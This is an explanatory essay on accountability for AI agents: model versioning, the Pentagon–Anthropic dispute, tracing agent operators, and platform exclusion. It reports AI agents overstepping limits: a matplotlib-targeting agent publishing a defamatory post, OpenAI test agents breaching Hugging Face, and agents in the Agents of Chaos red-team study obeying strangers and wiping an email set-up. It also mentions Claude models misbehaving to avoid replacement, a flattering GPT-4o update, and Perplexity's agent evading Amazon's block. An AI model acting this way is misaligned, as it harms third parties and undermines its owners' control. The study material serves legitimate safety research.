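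The agent's changes to itself are harder to spot. Suppose a delivery of printer paper to a shop arrives late, and the shop's agent saves a note that reads "this supplier is slow, order early". A month later, the agent is buying paper two weeks sooner than the owner wants. Nobody at the shop decided to change the buying policy, but only the shop can read and delete the notes, so the shop has to answer for them. It could save a dated copy of the notes every night and have the harness block any new note about quantities or prices until the owner approves it. Some agents also write skills, which are saved instructions that the agent loads each time it does a particular task, so a mistake in a skill repeats.

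### A new model under an old name

Model developers commonly offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot name refers to one fixed version, often by its date, and an operator that specifies one has "pinned" its version. An alias refers to whichever version the developer currently recommends, and the developer can switch it to a new model without any action by the operator.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic advised customers to pin model versions for software in regular use. Google promised in its documentation to give two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind a "latest" name. That is enough time for a company with a testing team to test the new model, but a shop may not see the email, which goes to whoever opened the account.

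Pinning a model version fixes its weights but not the systems that serve it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although the models had not changed. In the worst hour, one fault misrouted 16 percent of the requests meant for one model. A customer who had pinned that model would have had no reason to suspect that the developer had caused the problem.

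OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a developer can undo a change of model. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Measurements from testing before release looked good, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April. Two days later it added instructions to limit the flattery, because instructions are quick to change. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day, and the model name shown to users stayed the same throughout.

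A rollback like this restores the model's earlier behaviour but does not undo what the agent did while the new model was running. If the shop's agent bought 120 boxes of paper in that time, restoring the old model would not reverse the purchase.

### How an update could cause the duplicate orders

Suppose the shop's harness has always had the bug that loses the record of a purchase after a restart. The old model happened to check the marketplace's order history before every purchase, so it found the earlier order and didn't buy again. The owner restarted the agent 50 times in testing and never got a duplicate order.

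The developer then moves the alias to a new model. After one restart in fifty, this model saves time by skipping the lookup when its own notes show no recent order. One night the harness restarts, and the new model skips the lookup and starts placing orders.

Repeating the old tests might not have caught this. If each restart has a 2 percent chance of producing the fault, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no fault in 50 tests is

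0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

so the owner would have passed the new model more than a third of the time. It takes about 150 tests to reduce that chance to 5 percent. A better precaution is to make the harness check the order history itself before it submits anything, which turns a habit of the model into a rule in the software.

Each party needs different information to account for what happened that night. The shop needs to know which model version produced each order, so its harness should log the version as well as the alias it requested. The shop also needs its old test results to show that anything changed. The model developer needs to know when it moved the alias and how the two versions differ in their use of tools. It probably never tested this harness, but it could have reported that the new model generally makes fewer lookups. The harness authors need to know that their software relied on a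 check that its code didn't require. The employee only needs to know that the model has changed and whom to call if too many boxes arrive.

Without the version log, each party can plausibly blame another. The developer can truthfully cite the bug, the harness authors their months without trouble, and the shop its tests.

### Retirement as a forced change

A pinned version lasts only until the developer retires it. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI published a list of retirement dates with a suggested replacement for each model. Customers had no comparable notice when Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026. Such notice is much better than none, but the operator must still choose between a model it has not tested and no agent. The shop didn't ask for the change, but it has to pay for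 the new tests and is the first party the marketplace will contact if those tests miss a problem.

People who use a model through an app have less say. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they were attached to its manner. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some business customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until April.

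Customers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept access after both withdrawals from the app. This seems to be because OpenAI had promised businesses named versions and retirement dates, while app subscribers chose from a menu that OpenAI could change. The August protest worked because it was loud, but a notice period would protect subscribers more reliably.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it has about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have welfare that matters. It also cited tests in which Claude models misbehaved to avoid being replaced.

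Keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring a model back but does not oblige it to. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users of its app and, on request, to software customers. A shop whose agent depended on another retired model could not demand the same access, and stored weights do not help an operator who cannot run them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

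The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, worried that a developer might deliberately change a model, whereas most operators worry about careless changes. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

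In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which he made formal on 3 March.

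Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic's challenges went to different courts. Judge Lin in California set aside the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 by two votes to one on 25 September.

### What Anthropic could alter

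The Pentagon's case began with a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought somebody had crossed one of its red lines. Judge Lin found no evidence for this claim, and the government stopped defending it. Once the Pentagon had a Claude Gov model on its systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. The model was static, so it could not drift by itself. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that a monitor attached to the model gave them, and the monitor could not block anything.

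The ban on two uses was therefore only a contractual promise, and Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken it. Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Having to call for permission would be seriously inconvenient in a war, but it would not give Anthropic technical control over the model.

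Anthropic did have power over the next version. It cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. In the terms of the shop example, the Pentagon had pinned its version on machines that Anthropic couldn't reach, and no alias could move without the Pentagon's consent.

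*No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the appeals court it had no such switch. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the question of a real-time kill switch because the Pentagon was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

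The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focuses on what Anthropic puts into a model before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and follow a set of written principles, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The reply to the "no kill switch" argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), was that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, each of which Anthropic will shape.

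This is a fair point about military technology, since a year-old model may be far behind an opponent's. The evidence of past refusals is weaker. One incident that the government raised repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, with its stricter safeguards. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and she found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless.

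### Why the courts reached different results

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin held that this definition refers to covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its function, and it doesn't mention an adversary.

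According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it, neither of which requires a bad motive. Training Claude to refuse a task could therefore count as manipulating its design to deny a function, even if everyone knows about the training. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

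Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the terms beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Bot Mutiny also reports her warning that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Her reading seems better. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading nearly all of them could qualify as supply-chain risks, and the Secretary could choose which to exclude. CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a similar criticism, though it had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The words "any person" do support the majority, because they are hard to reconcile with a law aimed only at foreign enemies.

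The courts also disagreed about motive. Judge Lin found that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive about contract language and written "I think we are very close here". The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

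The courts also disagreed about milder measures. The government must find that such measures are not reasonably available before it excludes a supplier. Judge Lin found nothing in the record about which ones the Pentagon had considered, and pointed out that it could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing rules. The appeals court accepted a "clean break" as a way to avoid examining every contractor's use of Claude.

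On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The panel held that any error over notice was harmless because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's reasons, responded, and lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no decision on the petition by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 Act stands.

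### Whether developers should keep the power to change a model

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that the supplier of a mission-critical product creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer planning an operation needs to know what the software will do, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. Axios reported that the government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

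Anthropic's power to decide how the next version of Claude behaves is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it may do, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a special danger. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and a rival would have the same power over its own model. The remaining fear is that Anthropic would use this power against its customer, but the company had been unusually open about what it would refuse to do.

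The best argument for developer control is that developers find faults that operators cannot. Anthropic said it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. If it discovered that Claude Gov misreads a certain kind of map, it could only warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement. It would be unfair to blame Anthropic for leaving the deployed copy running, because it would have no technical means of stopping it. Anthropic would still be accountable for how it trained the model and how quickly it gave the warning, and the Pentagon would be accountable for what it did after the warning.

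The shop has the opposite problem, because it depends on a model that the developer can change overnight. It should pin its version and ask for a period when both the old and new models are available, so it can test the new one while using the old. It should not want a complete ban on changes. If the developer learns that a hidden message on a web page can make the model reveal card tokens, 60 days is too long to wait. The developer should block the dangerous behaviour at once, tell its customers the same day, and be ready to justify the fix if it breaks their agents.

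The customer could also take over the power to modify an agent. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, describes the Pentagon's need for intellectual property rights that would let it change and upgrade military AI systems with or without the contractor. With these rights, the Pentagon would depend less on any one company's red lines, but it would also take on much of the developer's responsibility. If the Pentagon retrained a model to remove a refusal and the model then misidentified a target, the developer could fairly be held responsible for weaknesses it knew about and failed to disclose, while the Pentagon would be responsible for the retraining.

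## Tracing an agent to a party who can stop it

The Pentagon knew which company had made its model, and Anthropic knew its customer, but people harmed by a stranger's agent often know much less. Suppose the shop's agent goes wrong in another way and starts emailing a small paper supplier every five minutes to ask where an order is. The owner could stop this in seconds, but the emails carry no phone number, and any reply goes to the agent. The supplier can block the address, but it can't tell the owner that something is wrong, and the agent may be doing the same to twenty other suppliers.

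A supplier can rely on the owner to stop an agent only if it can reach the owner. It may not need the owner's name to do this, since a message forwarded to an anonymous owner can still get the agent switched off. Holding the owner accountable for the harm afterwards usually requires knowing who they are.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes a February 2026 incident in which an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project accepted new code only if a human who understood the change was involved. The agent then looked up his past work and personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him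 of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

Shambaugh noticed quickly and published his own account, but he did not know whom to ask to stop the agent. OpenClaw is free software that was on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and no company ran those copies or could shut them down. He wrote that whoever deployed the agent was responsible for it in theory, but that in practice nobody could find out whose computer it was on. He could only post a public appeal to the operator, inviting a reply, anonymous if they preferred.

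The agent was easy to recognise by its name, blog and account on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share their code, but none of these led to a person. With a reader's help, Shambaugh used the account's public activity to work out that the agent had run for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. This unbroken activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it did not help him find the operator. To guard against impostors, he asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

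The operator eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports that the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" running on a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything the agent did. Any one company that received a complaint would therefore have had only part of the record, and the agent could have continued with another company's model.

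The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it went up. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an agent. He has no logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub, so he cannot confirm which is true.

The operator's conduct after publication is easier to judge. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days. The operator had the authority and the means to stop the agent, knew about the reaction, had plenty of time, and would have lost very little by switching it off. This meets all five conditions set out earlier, so the operator had a duty to stop it. An incident contact might not have changed much, because the operator already knew about the complaints. Naming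 the operator might have made more difference, since a person who expects consequences has more reason to act.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's eventual apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep its account as a public record. The account soon went quiet. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

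Around the same time, the news site Ars Technica also published false text about Shambaugh. Its article on the story included quotations that its reporter had generated with AI and attributed to him. The site admitted this in a statement, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew where to complain, and the statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh sees this as the ordinary system of reputation at work, and that system depends on people knowing who published what.

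### Hugging Face and the unknown intruder

When OpenAI's agents entered its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face was much better equipped than a lone volunteer, with a security team and its own AI tools for spotting intrusions. It still did not know where the agents came from. Most of the dates below come from Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

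| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agents begin the attack |
| 13 | The attack ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 18–19 | OpenAI employees begin to see signs that their own agents were involved, according to Reuters |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly names its models as the source |
| 28 | OpenAI says the models also got into four accounts on four other services |

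Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what a victim can do alone. The company fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It could not say whether the agents ran on open weights or on a commercial model, whose developer could have cut off their access.

The agents launched the main attack from computers at a cloud company, Modal Labs, where a customer had left an access point unsecured. Someone tracing the attack back through its connections would have reached Modal first and then the customer, but neither had sent the agents.

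Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. With the model's help, it went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days it would normally have expected. The log contained a detailed record of what the agents had done, but not the name of their operator.

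According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI realised that its test was connected to the intrusion only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials found in its own investigation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, puts the confirmation roughly ten days after the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) states that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This and Axios' account can both be true, since a company may notice that its agents are misbehaving without knowing whom they have harmed.

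Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own systems, so the delay did less damage than it might have. If the attack had continued, OpenAI could have halted it at the source, but Hugging Face would not have known to contact OpenAI. Hugging Face's defences did not protect the other services, whose owners OpenAI was still contacting in late July.

After its role in the incident became known, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and closed it to its own researchers. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, to assess the models' behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

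Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated consumer protection law, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. On 29 September, a public interest law group sued the company, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

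Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group filed the suit in a California state court and alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. Axios reports that OpenAI had dealt with a breach of its own systems by the agents in early July and believed it had fixed the problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI considers the suit without merit. On 16 July, when the only known culprit was unidentified software, nobody could have sued or subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion.

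### Agents of Chaos

Knowing who owns an agent does not always prevent trouble. In an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), agents caused plenty of trouble even though participants could easily find their owners. The researchers set up six named OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands, and they talked to people and to each other on Discord.

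Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions, and everyone else was a "non-owner". The paper presents eleven cases in which something went wrong and describes attacks that failed. Its aim was to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, so it does not estimate how often agents fail.

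In the first case, a non-owner called Natalie told an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this, and confirmed when Ash checked with her. Ash wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone.

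Ash's owner, Chris, found that the agent could no longer use its email and that the secret message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. He knew whom to ask about the damage, and he repaired it by reinstalling the software by hand. But nobody had asked him before the reset, although the set-up was his. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list Natalie, Chris, the agent, OpenClaw's developers and the company that trained the model, but they do not choose between them. This is another case of the problem of many hands, though this time all the parties are known.

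Agents often obeyed non-owners if a request was not obviously harmful. One researcher got a list of 124 emails from Ash by claiming to be in a hurry. The display-name trick described earlier, in which an agent shut itself down for a stranger, also comes from this study. In the original chat channel, Ash had noticed that the stranger's user ID did not match its owner's. The stranger then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the display name.

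An agent can also make the opposite mistake and reject its real owner. A researcher emailed two other agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents correctly rejected the email, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen. If the story had been true, the thief could have vouched for himself, and the real owner would have had no way to regain the agents' trust. An owner who relies on sending messages to an agent therefore needs a way to stop it that still works if someone steals the account.

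Owners make mistakes too. One saw two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, panicked, and took one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers set up a similar exchange on purpose, it went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process.

The paper concludes that responsibility for such agents is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". The claim about attribution seems slightly too strong for the mail server case, since Natalie knowingly approved the reset twice and Chris had given an experimental agent free access to his machine. The claim about enforcement is more convincing, because the agents had no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow, which left owners with mostly nominal authority over them.

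### What an agent could carry with it

Several researchers have proposed ways to connect an agent to the people behind it. The proposals complement each other, as the example of the shop's purchasing agent shows.

The first part is an agent identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information that other parties can look up. The paper compares this to identifying a particular aircraft as well as its model. One reason it gives is that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. The shop's harness would attach an ID to every order and email, so the marketplace could tell this agent from others using the same model.

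An agent's identifier needs to be linked to somebody responsible, and a credential can provide that link. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the person, a second describes the agent, and a third records that the person has authorised the agent to act. The issuer signs each token with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the token is genuine and unaltered.

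The third token also serves as a delegation record, because it can specify what the agent may do and when its authority ends. The shop's record might allow the agent to buy office supplies from one marketplace, up to $1,000 a day, until six o'clock on Friday. The marketplace would check the record before accepting an order. On the night of the duplicate orders, this would have capped the spending as a card limit would. Unlike a card limit, a delegation record can also cover free actions, such as sending emails or publishing posts.

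Activity logs record what the agent did under that authority. For each order, the shop should log the agent's ID, the delegation record, the model version and the time. The marketplace should also log the ID, so that the two records can be compared later. As Hugging Face's 17,000 logged events show, a thorough log can explain an incident, but without an agent ID the victim may still not know whom to contact.

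The last part is an incident contact, a phone number or address for someone who can stop the agent. Suppose the shop had set no spending limit, and the marketplace called this number after the sixth identical order, at 10:30. If the owner answered and stopped the agent at 10:45, it would have placed nine orders worth $2,700, and the owner could still cancel all of them under the marketplace's two-hour rule. An email to the address on the account would have gone unread until eight in the morning, by which time the agent would have placed 120 orders.

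In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argue that shared systems of this kind should work across companies, much as common protocols let any browser open any website. Shapira and colleagues summarise the functions as attribution, which ties actions to an agent or person; interaction, which covers oversight and communication; and response, which covers incident reports and undoing harmful actions. A rollback might have restored Ash's email set-up.

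The table gives a rough judgement of how much each part would have helped in the three cases.

| Part | matplotlib | Hugging Face | Agents of Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Little, as the agent already had a recognisable name | Little for the victim, but it might have helped OpenAI search its own records | Little, as everyone knew which agent was which |
| Credential tied to a person | A lot, as it could have led to the operator | Little, as an intruding agent would not present one | A lot, if the harness used it to tell the owner from an impostor |
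| Delegation record | Some, if it had required approval for blog posts | Little, as the agents used stolen credentials | A lot, if only the owner could approve a reset |
| Activity log | Some, as it could show whether the operator ordered the post | Some, if the companies had compared logs early | Little, as the researchers already had records |
| Incident contact | Perhaps little, as the operator knew of the complaints | Some, if Hugging Face could have asked every large developer at once | None, as the owner was easy to reach |

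The Hugging Face case is the hardest for these proposals, because an agent that breaks into a computer will not identify itself. An identifier works best for agents whose operators want other people to trust them. For intruders, a contact list of AI developers may be more useful. A victim could send the times and technical details of the intrusion to every developer on the list, and each could check whether its own agents had been active then.

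### Privacy, forgery and unregistered agents

A public register of agents and their owners could show a competitor which suppliers the shop was approaching, or expose a dissident who uses an agent to publish. Even Shambaugh, who had good reason to want the operator's name, withheld his clues. A registry could instead keep names private, forward urgent messages, and release a name only under a legal order or after a serious complaint. The paper supplier could then get the emails stopped without learning who the owner was. But owners would have to trust the registry not to leak their names or hand them over too readily. Logs raise a similar problem, so it seems better for operators to keep their own and disclose the relevant part after an incident.

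An identifier that is only a line of text is easy to forge, as the copied display name showed. A signed credential is much harder to fake, but it can be stolen. The agents that entered Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and an agent that stole the shop's token could make the shop look guilty. Short expiry times limit the damage, as does tying the token to a second key that never leaves the shop's server. Somebody also has to check the details at registration, because valid signatures can link actions to the same registered name but can't show that the name is real.

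People may also lie to an incident contact. A competitor might call the shop at night and demand that it shut down its agent. The owner should respond to such a call by checking the order history, which takes a minute, and should not let the agent act on a stranger's request.

The most serious objection is that the people most likely to cause harm will not register. Anyone can download OpenClaw and an open-weight model, run both at home, and leave out the identifier. Websites could restrict agents without one, but an agent that operates a browser may pass for a person, and requiring every visitor to prove they are human would burden many innocent people. Registration would still help with careless operators, who are probably far more common than malicious ones. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where an agent can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting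 people. That would cover the shop's agent but not a hobbyist's agent that only sorts files.

### How far adoption has gone

Shambaugh has called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their ownership and holding operators liable, and for platforms to have a duty to enforce those rules. In February 2026, the month of the attack on him, the US standards agency NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Shapira and colleagues, the initiative prioritizes standards for agent identity, authorization and security. These priorities are sensible, but choosing them is an early step, well before a standard is agreed on and companies adopt it. Shapira and colleagues also question whether current agents can support such standards, since a model receives instructions and ordinary data as the same kind of text. That is a good reason to have the harness or the website check credentials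 instead of the model.

Some companies have built parts of the system. In 2025, OpenAI began signing the web requests of its ChatGPT agent so that websites can verify that they come from OpenAI. A victim can use the signature to find out which company to contact, although the signature does not identify the customer using the agent. The same year, Google published a protocol for agent payments in which a customer signs a "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy. The mandate is close to the delegation record the shop needs, but it covers only purchases.

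Elsewhere, there is much less information for tracing an agent. Shambaugh noted that setting up OpenClaw on one's own machine required no identification, and that Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified X account. Elsayed and Jones found that agents inside companies usually run with the permissions of the employee who created them. A log may therefore record the employee's name but not that an agent was acting. OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agents recommended unique identifiers that lead back to a human. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents were active in another company's systems for days without anyone at that company knowing whose they were.

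The shop can have the harness add a contact number to every email the agent sends, without waiting for a standard. It can also give the marketplace the same number for emergencies, and someone has to be reachable on it at night.

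## The power of platforms to exclude agents

If nobody answers the shop's emergency number, the marketplace can still refuse the agent access. The cloud company can also act, but it has a different kind of power.

A hosting platform, such as a cloud company, can slow the agent's program, pause the server or close the customer's account, any of which affects what the agent does on every site. A site on which the agent acts can refuse its visits and orders, but the agent keeps running and may go to a competing site. Neither the host nor the site can usually change the agent, because the operator controls its instructions, memory and tools. A store that distributes agents can remove one from its listings, but installed copies keep working.

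| Measure | Who can take it | What it stops | How an agent may get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to automated visitors | Site | Agents designed to obey it | Ignore it |
| Rate limit | Site or host | Activity above a set speed | Work slowly, or use several accounts |
| Demand for identification | Site | Agents that identify themselves and lack approval | Pose as an ordinary browser |
| Account suspension | Site or host | Everything under that account, including the owner's own activity | Use another account |
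| Removal from a store | Store | New downloads from that store | Run from a copy already installed |

Websites usually list what automated visitors should not access in a file called robots.txt. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon used this file to exclude two OpenAI programs, but that the file is not legally binding and programs can ignore it. Amazon tried a technical barrier against the AI search company Perplexity, then sued it.

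### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled terms, but had then changed course. Amazon had put up a barrier against Comet on 19 August. Its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier.

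Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law, both of which prohibit hacking. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its agent as a human shopper and ignoring requests to stop. It argued that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" was still unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

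The users had given the agent permission and Amazon had refused it, so the courts had to decide whose decision counted. An earlier ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that a site can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that third party.

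On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order made before trial) against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Courthouse News. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold just before it was due to take effect on 17 March.

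On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical design that the ruling depended on. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on what to do next. On the evidence before the court, only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and not a person, so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges thought the Californian claim was also unlikely to succeed, because it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers.

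The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since much of it concerned the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best price or product. But the ruling covers only the two hacking laws and the facts then before the court. It leaves open claims in contract and tort, and the judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

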